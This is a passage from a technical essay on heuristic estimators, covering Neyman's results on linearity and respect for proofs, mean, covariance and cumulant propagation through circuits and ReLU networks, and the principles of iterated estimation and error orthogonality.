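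Linearity and respect for proofs therefore allow the estimate to be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The arguments hold equally well for a circuit that always outputs 0 (acceptance probability 0), for AND (1/4), and for a circuit that copies x₁ (1/2).

Even this range depends on the trivial bounds. If the only argument were the proof for x₁ = 0, the two requirements would permit any estimate for C[x₁ = 1], including 40, and the estimate for C would be half of it. In that case, Neyman's algorithm returns 0 for C. It also returns 0 for every circuit when it has no arguments, because its model has no terms to add.

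### A probability of minus one quarter

More information does not always make the estimates look more sensible. If we replace the earlier arguments with proofs of three exact facts, p(C) = 1/4, p(C[x₁ = 0]) = 0 and p(C[x₂ = 0]) = 0, the solver no longer has any freedom. The algorithm then gives the following estimates for individual inputs.

| x₁, x₂ | True output | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
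| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The two estimates with x₁ = 0 average to 0, as do the two with x₂ = 0, and all four average to 1/4. The estimates meet both requirements, but the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 on the input 0, 0 is negative. A proof that this output is nonnegative would raise the estimate to at least 0. But a circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such outputs, and a general proof covering all of them does not help, because respect for proofs only lets us turn it into a separate argument for each input.

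Another natural requirement is that estimates of probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Neyman proved that no efficient estimator can satisfy this requirement together with linearity and respect for proofs unless P = PP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and PP includes questions such as whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half its inputs. If the two classes were equal, an efficient algorithm could also count exactly how many inputs make a circuit output 1.

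The AND circuit shows how the proof works. Suppose every estimate must lie between 0 and 1. The two estimates with x₁ = 0 average to 0 and neither is negative, so both are 0. Likewise, both estimates with x₂ = 0 are 0. The estimate for the remaining input, 1, 1, must then be 1 to make the overall average 1/4, so these three averages determine the circuit's entire behaviour.

Neyman's proof does the same with logical formulas made of k clauses. Each clause joins three variables by "or", and extra inputs determine which of the variables are negated. A clause fails for one in eight choices of negations, so the average over all inputs is provably (7/8)ᵏ. Each clause is false under eight settings, and each setting has a short proof that the whole formula then outputs 0. If estimates must lie between 0 and 1, these 8k proofs force the estimate to 0 on every input where the formula is false. The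 estimates on the remaining inputs must then all be 1, or the average would be less than (7/8)ᵏ. An efficient estimator with all three properties could therefore count the solutions of any such formula.

So anyone who insists on linearity and respect for proofs has to accept an estimated probability like −1/4 in some cases. I think this is tolerable if the quantity of interest is an average over many inputs, where such errors can cancel. It is more awkward when the estimate is for a single input.

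### How irrelevant facts change the answer

The larger objection to the algorithm is that it chooses arbitrarily among the permitted estimates, since nothing makes the solution its solver finds better than the others. One could instead take the centroid of the permitted region, the average of all its points. For the AND circuit, with the original arguments, this gives t = 1/2 and an estimate of 1/4. That is exactly right, but only by luck, since the circuit that copies x₁ would also get 1/4.

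Neyman shows that the centroid also has a defect. If all we know about three circuits C₁, C₂ and C₃ is that each acceptance probability lies between 0 and 1, the centroid gives 1/2 for each, as it should. A fourth circuit D outputs 1 exactly when all three of the others do. Then p(D) is at least 0, at most the smallest of the three acceptance probabilities, and at least p(C₁) + p(C₂) + p(C₃) − 2. Supplying these facts as arguments raises the estimate for C₁ from 1/2 to 14/25 (0.56), even though they hold whatever the three circuits are.

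The estimate moves even though nobody has learned anything about C₁, because high values of the three probabilities allow a wider range of p(D) than low ones do. If all three are 0.1, p(D) can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1. If all three are 0.9, it can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, a range twice as wide. The permitted region is therefore wider at the high end, which shifts its centroid that way. An estimate for one part of a network would depend in the same way on which other parts somebody happened to mention.

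The algorithm does better when the arguments largely determine its estimate. If they give average acceptance probabilities for families of related formulas, its estimate reduces to an ordinary linear regression. Neyman tested that regression on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, and it explained 78% of the variance in the true values. That result is respectable, but it depends on the arguments, because linearity and respect for proofs give no guidance where the arguments leave the answer undetermined. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues similarly found the two requirements compelling but too weak to single out a reasonable estimator.

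### Irrelevance, repetition and order

One requirement on the 2022 list, independence of irrelevant arguments, addresses this kind of defect. It requires that the estimate of X stay the same when an argument with no bearing on X is added. The solver's arbitrary choice and the centroid both violate it. Christiano and colleagues stated the requirement only informally, and Neyman found that "irrelevant" appears difficult to define formally.

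Part of the difficulty is that an argument's relevance depends on which other arguments are present. For example, the inequality p(D) ≤ p(C₁) holds for any circuits, so by itself it is no evidence about C₁. But if somebody also proves that p(D) is at least 0.9, the two facts together establish that p(C₁) is at least 0.9. We therefore cannot sort arguments in advance into relevant and irrelevant ones. We also cannot define an irrelevant argument as one that leaves the estimate unchanged, because every estimator would then pass.

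The estimate must depend only on which arguments are given, not on their order or how often each is repeated. The 2022 paper had to state this as a requirement because it wrote the arguments as a sequence. In the later notation G(Y | Π), the requirement holds automatically because Π is a set, which has no order or duplicates.

A real program still has to read the set in some order, and a solver that stops at the first acceptable solution may stop at a different one if the constraints arrive in a different order. The centroid depends on neither order nor repetition, so it passes this test, although it fails the one on irrelevant arguments. The requirement also doesn't cover reworded proofs, because a reworded proof is a new argument. Only the vaguer rule about irrelevance would stop an estimator from counting the same reason twice in different words.

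### Why steady improvement is not on the list

Christiano and colleagues left one attractive requirement out on purpose. Monotonic improvement would mean that a further argument π* never increases the error:

|G(X | Π, π*) − X| ≤ |G(X | Π) − X|.

The example of the twenty digits already violates this, since the estimate was further from the truth after four correct arguments than after none. A smaller example from Christiano and colleagues shows more clearly why no estimator could do better. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with nothing to suggest which, so that the estimates for each and for their sum are all 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate of the sum to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

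Suppose we enforced the requirement anyway. If A = 1, the true sum is 3, 1 or −1. To do no worse than the original estimate of 0, the new estimate would have to lie between 0 and 6 in the first case, between 0 and 2 in the second, and between −2 and 0 in the third. Without any argument about B or C, the estimator can't distinguish the three cases, so it would have to keep its estimate of the sum at 0, the only number that satisfies all of them, despite the proof that A = 1. Since the estimate of A is now 1, linearity would then force the estimate of B + C down to −1, although no argument supports that change.

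We can reasonably ask only that estimates improve on average. If the four combinations of B and C are equally likely, moving the estimate from 0 to 1 brings it closer to the truth in three of them and lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2. This holds only if nobody chose to reveal A because of the direction it would move the estimate.

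## Checking how products and nonlinear units are handled

Linearity determines the estimate of a sum once each term has an estimate. A layer of a neural network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then passes each sum through a nonlinear unit. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Linearity does not determine the estimate of a nonlinear unit's output, or of the product of two quantities that both vary.

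Two units are enough to show the difficulty. Let x be a standard normal input (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). For any x, one unit outputs |x| and the other outputs 0. Since h₁ − h₂ = x and x has mean 0, a short proof and linearity force the estimates for the averages of h₁ and h₂ to be equal. A second proof, that neither unit is ever negative, rules out estimates below 0. Given only these two proofs, an estimator could return 0, 0.4 or 1,000 for both averages without violating linearity or respect for proofs.

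The true average of h₁ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimator that passes only the mean of x through the unit predicts ReLU(0) = 0. This is too low because ReLU sets the negative inputs, which cancel the positive ones in the average of x, to zero.

The estimate for the product h₁h₂ is wrong for another reason. Even if the estimator has the correct average for each unit, the presumption of independence gives 0.399 × 0.399, or about 0.159, for the average of the product. But h₁h₂ is always 0, because x and −x are never both positive. The estimator lacks the covariance of h₁ and h₂, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, here 0 − 0.159 = −0.159. An argument that supplies this covariance brings the estimate to 0.

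### Mean propagation

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues studied this problem in arithmetic circuits, where each node is an input, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the goal is to estimate the circuit's average output.

Their simplest method, mean propagation, goes through the nodes in order and stores an estimated mean for each. An input gets 0 and a constant gets its own value. A sum gets the sum of the two stored means, and a product gets their product. The rule for sums is exact if the means going in are right. The rule for products relies on the presumption of independence.

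This method goes wrong when the same variable appears in both factors of a product. It gives 0 × 0 = 0 for the average of z², when the true value is 1. In the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0, but the true average is 1. Logic circuits have the same problem. In one example from the 2022 paper, two AND gates with a common input feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Presuming independence at every gate gives each AND gate a probability of 3/8 and the output a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, but the circuit outputs 1 on only 2 of its 8 possible inputs.

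A ReLU is neither a sum nor a product, so it needs a rule of its own, and the rule has to use the spread of the input as well as its mean. If the input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unit's average output is

μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For h₁, μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the formula gives φ(0), which is the correct 0.399. According to Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, this formula first appeared in the context of neural networks in a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton. ARC's more recent version of mean propagation, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, stores each layer's average variance alongside the means, so it gets h₁ right.

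### Covariance propagation

The natural next step is to store a covariance σᵢⱼ for every pair of nodes as well as a mean μᵢ for every node. (σᵢᵢ is the variance of node i.) If node k is the sum of nodes a and b, its covariance with any earlier node j is σⱼₐ + σⱼᵦ, where the subscript β stands for node b. If node k is the product of a and b, Christiano and colleagues use these two rules:

- mean of k = μₐμᵦ + σₐᵦ
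- covariance of k with j = μᵦσⱼₐ + μₐσⱼᵦ

The rule for the mean is exact. It corrects the estimated mean of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), whose factors have covariance 1, and it gives a mean of 0 for h₁h₂ once the estimator has the right covariance.

The rule for the covariance is a guess. How a product varies with a third quantity depends on how its two factors and that quantity vary together, which pairwise covariances don't determine. The method therefore assumes that all three are jointly normal. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, the joint normal distribution has the maximum entropy for the known means and covariances, meaning that it adds the least information beyond them. Second, if the true distribution is not normal, there is no obvious direction in which to expect the error.

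The guess can fail quickly when a standard normal variable z is squared repeatedly. Covariance propagation correctly gives 1 for the average of z² and 3 for the average of z⁴, but it gives 25 for the average of z⁸, which is actually 105. The last step needs the variance of z⁴, which the method calculates as if z² were normal with mean 1 and variance 2. Unlike that normal variable, z² is never negative and has a long upper tail, which contributes most of the average of z⁸.

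For ReLU units, the method also has to turn the covariance of two inputs into the covariance of two outputs. Wright and colleagues derived a general formula for normal inputs, as an infinite series. For two ReLU units whose inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, it begins

covariance of the outputs = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

In the running example the inputs are x and −x, so ρ is −1. The terms are −0.25, 0.080, 0.007 and so on, and they add up to −0.159, the correct value.

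ARC's 2026 algorithm for covariance propagation keeps only the first term when the two units are different. That term is −0.25 here, so the estimated average of h₁h₂ is 0.159 − 0.25 = −0.091, even though neither h₁ nor h₂ is ever negative. Adding the next term raises the estimate to −0.011, and adding the one after that raises it to −0.005. Every later term is positive or zero, so the estimate approaches 0 but stays negative wherever the series stops.

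The shortcut makes more sense in the networks ARC designed it for. In a wide layer of n units with random weights, the correlation between two different units is usually on the order of 1/√n. With 256 units this is about 1/16, and the omitted terms amount to only about 2% of the first term. But a unit's correlation with itself is always 1, so the shortcut would be inaccurate for variances at any width. It would give 0.25 for the variance of h₁, which is really 0.341. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* therefore calculates each unit's variance with the exact formula for a normal input and uses the shortcut only for pairs of different units.

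### A second layer

So far the inputs to the ReLU units have been exactly normal, but after one layer they no longer are. Suppose a third unit computes h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which equals ReLU(|x| − 1). Its input has mean −0.202, never falls below −1, and has a long right tail. The formula for the average output of a ReLU assumes a normal input, but an estimator that stores only means and covariances has to use it anyway, and the result depends on what the estimator has stored.

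| What the estimate uses | Estimated average of h₃ |
|---|---|
| means only | 0 |
| means and variances, with h₁ and h₂ presumed independent | 0.238 |
| the covariance from the first term of the series, −0.25 | 0.088 |
| the exact covariance, −0.159 | 0.153 |
| the exact covariance and a correction for skewness | 0.165 |
| true average | 0.167 |

The covariance matters here even though nothing is multiplied. The average output of a ReLU depends on the spread of its input, and the spread of h₁ + h₂ depends on whether the two units tend to be large together. Assuming independence overestimates this spread, because h₁ is 0 whenever h₂ is positive. Some of the earlier methods that Wright and colleagues review stored variances but not covariances, as in the row with 0.238.

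With the exact covariance, all the remaining error comes from treating |x| − 1 as normal. Correcting for its skewness, a third-order statistic that measures how lopsided its distribution is, removes most of that error.

### Joint cumulants

The joint cumulant of n variables, written κ(X₁, …, Xₙ), measures the part of their relation that smaller groups of them do not account for. Each way of dividing the variables into groups gives a product of the groups' cumulants. Cumulants are defined so that these products, added over every such division, equal the average of X₁ · X₂ · … · Xₙ.

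With one variable there is only one group, so κ(X) is the mean. Two variables can form one group or two, which gives

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Three variables can be divided in five ways:

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The same variable may appear more than once, as in h₁²h₂, which is always 0. The first four terms on the right are then 0.063, 0.136, −0.063 and −0.063, which add up to 0.072 after rounding. Since the average of h₁²h₂ is 0, the third-order cumulant κ(h₁, h₁, h₂) must be −0.072. An estimator that uses the exact means and covariances but sets third-order cumulants to 0 would estimate this average as 0.072.

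Cumulants extend the presumption of independence to larger groups of variables. If X and Y are independent, every cumulant that includes both is 0. Christiano and colleagues propose assuming that the joint cumulant of any group of variables is 0 until someone points out a relation among them. For two variables, this gives the familiar rule of multiplying the averages. For three, it means treating them as jointly normal, because all cumulants of a normal distribution of third order or higher are 0.

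### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation applies this default throughout a circuit. The rule for sums is exact. If R stands for any list of other nodes, then

κ(a + b, R) = κ(a, R) + κ(b, R).

For products, the rule is

κ(ab, R) = κ(a, b, R) + the sum of κ(a, S) · κ(b, T) over all ways of splitting R into two lists S and T, either of which may be empty.

(The pseudocode in the 2022 paper has *a* in both factors of the last term, which must be a slip.) When R is empty, the formula is the rule for the mean of a product. When R contains one node, it is the earlier rule for covariances plus the term κ(a, b, R), which covariance propagation sets to 0.

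The product rule is also exact, but a cumulant of order r that includes a product depends on a cumulant of order r + 1 among the factors. An estimator that stops at a fixed order K therefore lacks the cumulants of order K + 1 that it needs for its order K results, and it uses 0 in their place. The errors can then grow from one step to the next, as in the repeated squaring.

Storing more cumulants usually improves the estimate, but not always. In unpublished experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that higher orders kept improving their estimates. For h₃, the third-order correction brings the estimate from 0.153 to 0.165, but the fourth-cumulant term then lowers it to 0.158, further from the true value of 0.167. A term in the square of the third cumulant brings it back to 0.165. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* also reports that raising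 K can make the estimates worse in narrow networks.

The amount of computation rises steeply with K. A circuit with m nodes has m means, about m²/2 covariances and about m³/6 third-order cumulants. In a layered network of width n, the basic algorithm takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹ per layer. At a width of 256, the two largest terms in ARC's operation counts add up to about 280,000 operations per layer for K = 1, 120 million for K = 2, 14 billion for K = 3 and 2.3 trillion for K = 4. Storing the cumulants more compactly saves roughly a factor of n from the third order onwards, but the constants are larger.

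### Arguments as lists of correlations

Most of the cumulants in a large circuit may be close to 0, so calculating them all would be wasteful. The sparse versions of these methods calculate only the cumulants listed in an argument and treat the rest as 0. For covariances, an argument π is a list of pairs of nodes. To combine several arguments, the estimator uses the union of their lists. Its running time grows with the size of the circuit plus the number of pairs, rather than with the square of the circuit's size.

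A list of covariances for the estimator to calculate is one of the few concrete proposals for what an argument could be. The list doesn't give their values, so it cannot contain a false statement, though a badly chosen list can still produce a bad estimate. In the running example, a useful list would include the pair (h₁, h₂).

However, a list of this kind can express very little. For example, h₁h₂ is always 0 because x and −x are never both positive, but this proof is not a pair of nodes, so it cannot go in the list. An argument can only list the covariance, and the estimator then computes a value for it, which may be −0.25.

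### Attempts on small networks

Covariance propagation works better on networks when the input to each unit is close to normal. We can expect this in wide layers because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly related terms tends towards a normal distribution, even if the terms themselves are far from normal. The unit h₃ adds only two terms, and these are strongly related, so the theorem does not apply to it.

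For a network with one hidden layer and a normally distributed input, the average output can be computed exactly. Each hidden unit receives an exactly normal input, so the formula for a single unit gives its exact average, and the average output is the weighted sum of these averages. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact expressions for the mean and variance of the output of such networks with ReLU units.

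Deeper networks require the approximation. Christiano and colleagues tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow networks, and often found its estimates much more reasonable than those of mean propagation. They also said that they could not justify the method formally, and that it is easy to construct circuits on which it does worse than having no estimate. Wright and colleagues applied their series to trained networks and reported more accurate output distributions than earlier approximations. Fischer and colleagues had already used a similar method in 2022 to train small networks, including on images of handwritten digits, with separate input statistics for each class of image.

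ARC has since made cumulant propagation accurate enough to beat random sampling on wide networks with random weights. Training will probably make the problem harder, because it may create the kind of relation that these methods drop. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to become much more important in trained networks, and suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which ones to track, updated after each training step. This advice would be a sparse list of the 2022 kind, but nobody has yet shown how to find a good one for a trained network.

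### Squares with negative averages

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues judged that cumulant propagation had all the properties they wanted except respect for proofs, and they called the method inadequate for that reason. Besides the negative averages of squares already mentioned, it can give probabilities below 0 or above 1 for logic circuits rewritten as arithmetic.

Their simplest counterexample has three variables X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. The estimator has not calculated the covariance of X and Z, so it assumes 0. Expanding the square gives

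E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z),

and the estimate is −1.2. The default of 0 was never possible here. Two variables that both follow Y so closely must also follow each other, and their covariance has to be at least 0.62. The maximum entropy distribution with the known covariances gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average of the square is then 0.42.

The problem gets worse with longer chains. If five variables each have variance 1, each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9, and the estimator is given no other covariances, it estimates the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ as −2.2. With a hundred variables and alternating signs, it gives −78.2, which is a worse estimate than 0. The maximum entropy rule, which multiplies the covariances along the chain, gives about 1 for the five variables. Christiano and colleagues can apply that rule efficiently to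 chains and tree-shaped patterns, but do not know how to extend it to every pattern of missing covariances.

One could reply that the estimator should just calculate all the covariances. This takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, which may be acceptable. But the problem returns at higher orders, where calculating everything can take exponential time. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and nobody has calculated the sixth. Setting the sixth to 0 makes the average of X⁶ equal to 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515. The average of X⁴ is 103, so

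E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(The 2022 paper has −8,485 because it uses 100 instead of 103.) With these values for the variance and the fourth moment, the average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609, so the default was again impossible.

Maximum entropy gives no best guess in this case, because no distribution reaches the maximum. Moving a tiny amount of a normal distribution's probability very far out supplies the required fourth cumulant and hardly changes the entropy. As one moves less probability further out, the entropy approaches that of the normal distribution, while the sixth cumulant grows without limit. In a related case with six variables, the estimator is given the joint distribution of every five but not the six-way cumulant. A maximum entropy distribution exists there, but Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to approximate it. Squared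 products of many correlated normal variables cause similar problems.

They also rejected ignoring the information that leads to the negative estimates. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean 0, the covariance of A and B is 1, and so is that of C and D. Cumulant propagation estimates the average of ABCD as 1 × 1 = 1, and the two covariances are a good reason to expect a positive average. An estimator that ignored them and presumed independence would return 0. This could avoid some absurd results elsewhere, but if an estimator may discard such reasons, it is hard to see which ones it should keep.

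A negative estimate can be more accurate than a non-negative one, even when the product is provably non-negative. For h₁h₂, −0.091 is closer to the true value of 0 than 0.159, the estimate that comes from presuming independence. A single negative estimate may therefore be a tolerable approximation. The chains are more troubling because their error grows with the number of variables, and nothing in the method limits it. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues made it their research priority to find an estimator that uses the same information about correlations but never gives a sum of squares a negative average.

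## Checking whether the estimator can predict its own errors

Squares are never negative, so when covariance propagation returns −1.2 for the average of a square, we can tell that the estimate is at least 1.2 too low without knowing the true average. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues generalized this objection into the principle of unpredictable errors. Under this principle, an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors from the arguments it already has, because it could have corrected any error it could predict.

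### What a Bayesian cannot foresee

The principle comes from Bayesian reasoning. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a test detects 90% of the ill patients but also gives a positive result for 10% of the healthy ones. Before the test, a doctor gives each patient a 10% chance of being ill. A positive result, which 18% of patients get, raises this to 50%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1.2%. The average of the two later estimates, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2%, which equals her original 10%. If the average were 15%, she would have reason to estimate 15% before the test.

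Probability theorists call this the martingale property. The law of iterated expectations states it in general. If H stands for some information and H′ for a part of it, then

E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′].

Someone who has only H′ expects that learning the rest of H will, on average, leave their expectation of Y unchanged.

A stronger law, which Christiano and colleagues call the projection law, concerns the errors that remain after the update. Let Y be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. Half of the patients who test positive are ill, so the doctor's errors in that group are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often and average 0. Her errors also average 0 among the patients who test negative. Nothing she could calculate from the test result would therefore help her predict her error. In symbols, for any other quantity X,

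E[(Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′] = 0.

The name comes from geometry. If we treat quantities as points in space and the average product of two quantities as their dot product, the quantities we can calculate from H form a flat surface. The best estimate of Y is the point on that surface nearest to Y, and the error is the line from that point to Y, which is at right angles to the surface.

### Iterated estimation

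Iterated estimation is the first of these laws with G in place of E. For every expression Y, every set of arguments Π, and every set Π′ contained in Π, it requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G(Y | Π) is a program that runs the estimator on Y with all the arguments in Π. The outer G uses only Π′ to estimate the number this program will return.

In the square-root example, the estimate of the sum is 90.5 once the estimator has π₁₀₁, the proof that the first digit is 5. Now suppose it has to estimate what its estimate will be once it also has π₁₀₂. If the sixth digit of √102 is d, the later estimate will be 5 + d + 18 × 4.5, or 86 + d. The estimator has no argument about d, so it uses 4.5 and predicts a later estimate of 90.5. The digit is really 4, which makes the later estimate 90, but the requirement allows this error.

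The outer G does not use π₁₀₂, even though π₁₀₂ is written out in the expression it has to estimate. This may seem perverse, and Neyman gives it as a reason for scepticism in his thesis, where he describes the outer G as "blinded" to the extra arguments. He answers that an estimator should use only what is shown in its arguments, which is also why it may leave 2 · 2 unevaluated. Christiano and colleagues add that combining arguments is difficult in general, so they don't want the estimator to guess the result of combining arguments that nobody has given it.

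The condition that Π contains Π′ is essential. If the outer G has π₁₀₁ and the inner G has no arguments, the outer G should predict that the inner G's estimate of Y is 90, even though its own is 90.5. The two sides should differ in this case because the inner estimate was made without π₁₀₁.

If both have the same arguments, iterated estimation and linearity together give

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0,

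which means that the estimator expects its present error to be 0. Even this does not follow from the earlier requirements. An estimator must return 90.5 for the constant 90.5, but G(Y | π₁₀₁) is a program that happens to return 90.5. Without a proof of what that program returns, linearity and respect for proofs would let the estimator give 90.5 for Y and 12 for its own estimate of Y.

### Error orthogonality

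The counterpart of the projection law is error orthogonality. For all expressions X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π, it requires

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The outer G uses the arguments in Π₂ to estimate the product of the estimate of X from Π₁ and the error in the estimate of Y from Π. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with four cases, in which Y is the sum of the twenty digits and X is the sixth digit of √101.

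| Estimate of Y uses (Π) | Estimate of X uses (Π₁) | Outer G has (Π₂) | Estimated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | nothing | 0 |
| nothing | nothing | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
| nothing | π₁₀₁ | nothing | 8.25 |

In the top row, the outer G is given that the estimate of X is 5, and its expected value for the error in the estimate of Y is 0, so the product is 0.

In the next row, the outer G does not have the digit. If the digit is d, the inner estimate of Y will be d + 85.5, which is also the outer G's best estimate of Y in that case. The expected error is therefore 0 for every d, and multiplying by d leaves it at 0.

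The other two rows break the condition that Π contains both of the other sets. When only the outer G has π₁₀₁, it estimates Y as 90.5 and treats the inner estimates, 90 and 4.5, as known. The product is then (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25.

In the last row, the estimate of Y stays at 90 whatever the digit is, while the estimate of X is the digit itself. A high digit makes the sum more likely to be above 90, so the product is positive. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is positive, but if the digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and is unrelated to the other digits, the product equals the variance of a random digit, 8.25.

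A value other than 0 means that adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y. Where the product is 2.25, the best multiple is one ninth, which adds 4.5/9 = 0.5 and raises the estimate from 90 to the correct 90.5. Where the product is 8.25, adding about 0.29 times the digit d works best, and lowers the expected squared error from 165 to 162.6. If we can also add a constant, the best correction is d − 4.5, which lowers the error to 156.75. The corrected estimate is then 85.5 + d, the same as the estimator would have given with π₁₀₁.

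The errors in these two rows are predictable for different reasons. With 2.25, both inner estimates are known numbers and the estimate of Y is 0.5 too low. With 8.25, the expected error is 0, but the error varies with the digit. Neither value is evidence of a flaw in the estimator, which returned 90 without having π₁₀₁. A value other than 0 while the condition held would mean that the estimator had the relevant argument and failed to use it.

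### Pulling out known factors

Neyman took a further requirement from conditional expectation. In the notation of the 2024 paper, if Π contains Π′, then

G(G(X | Π′) · Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π).

An estimator that has Π also has everything in Π′, so it should be able to compute the estimate of X it would give from Π′ alone, and should treat that estimate as a fixed number. For example, the estimate of X without arguments is 4.5, so an estimator with π₁₀₁ should estimate the product of that earlier estimate and Y as 4.5 × 90.5 = 407.25. Linearity would justify factoring out the number 4.5, but not a program that returns 4.5.

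This requirement fills a gap between the other two. In probability theory, setting X to 1 in the projection law gives the law of iterated expectations. One would expect error orthogonality to include iterated estimation in the same way, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it does not. With X = 1, the expression still contains the factor G(1 | Π₁), which is a program that returns 1, and nothing so far allows the outer G to drop it. Pulling out known factors does allow this if we let Π₁ be empty. The factor comes out as 1, and what is left is

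G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π₂) = 0,

which linearity turns into iterated estimation.

The reverse derivation works whenever the outer G is given all the arguments in Π₁. The estimate of X is then a known number that can be pulled out of the outer estimate, and iterated estimation makes the expected error 0. If some of those arguments are missing, as in the second row of the table, the estimate of X can't be treated as known. The derivation then fails, and error orthogonality has to be required separately.

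### Passing by a special rule

All of these equations contain G inside G, so an estimator could satisfy them without estimating well. Given arguments Π′, it could check whether its input has the form G(Y | Π) for some Π that contains Π′, and if so, return G(Y | Π′). Iterated estimation would then hold however bad the estimates were. The 2022 paper's estimator, whose four halves added up to 2, would pass after this change.

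Asking the estimator about a copy of G with renamed variables exposes the trick. The copy returns the same numbers as G, but the special rule does not apply to it, so the estimator could return anything for the copy until it received a proof that the two programs agree.

Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how the estimator treats expressions in general, and illustrate this with a proof verifier V. For a statement x and a supposed proof π, consider the statement "if V accepts π as a proof of x, then x". This always has a proof. If V accepts π, then π proves x and therefore the whole statement. If V rejects π, a record of V's computation proves that the condition is false, which makes the whole statement true. A programmer could make V recognise statements of this form and accept their proofs without checking them. V's answers would be right, but it ought to check these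 proofs step by step like any others.

A verifier already has a general method that handles the special statements correctly. The aim is to find a similar method for estimators, from which iterated estimation should follow, but nobody has one yet.

Respect for proofs might prevent the trick. Suppose Π′ contains a proof that the later estimate G(Y | Π) will be at least 91, but no proof that Y itself is at least 91. Respect for proofs requires the outer G to return at least 91, whereas the special rule returns the present estimate of Y, which might be 90.5. The estimator could satisfy both only by raising its present estimate to 91 or more, as a sensible person would on learning that they will soon have good reason to say 91. However, Π contains Π′, so the proof would have to be about a set of arguments that includes the proof itself, which makes it hard to tell how often this conflict would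 arise.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether iterated estimation and error orthogonality rule out some of the estimators that satisfy linearity and respect for proofs, or whether a trivial special rule could repair every such estimator. Neyman's algorithm for circuits does not settle this as it stands, because it accepts only Boolean circuits and its own estimate is the output of a more general program. Neyman sees no fundamental obstacle to letting an estimator accept arbitrary programs that return a number.

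### Nothing about simple inputs

Even when cheating is ruled out, these properties give little help in finding an estimator. For the two-input AND circuit, linearity and respect for proofs at least confined the estimate to between 0 and 1/2. Iterated estimation gives no such bound, because even its simplest instances refer to the estimator's own code. For example, it requires the estimator G to give an estimate of 2 for "run G on the constant 2". We can't use that requirement without knowing G's code, and G is what we are trying to find.

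The properties also allow estimates that are consistently wrong. Suppose an estimator uses an average of 7 for each unseen digit, rather than 4.5. Its estimate of the sum of the twenty digits starts at 140, moves to 138, 135, 129 and 131 after the first four proofs, and ends at the true sum of 78. Iterated estimation holds throughout, because the estimator always predicts an average of 7 for the next digit and so predicts no change on average. Anyone watching would notice the downward trend well before the end. Similarly, other people may be able to foresee the updates of a Bayesian with a bad prior, even though she cannot. ARC therefore describes iterated estimation and error orthogonality as primarily "soundness" conditions, which require estimates to be internally consistent.

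Pulling out known factors probably has the same difficulties, because it also concerns the estimator's estimates of its own output. Christiano and colleagues still believe that a good estimator, if there is one, should obey some formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but they have no version they find satisfactory.

### Learning from a track record

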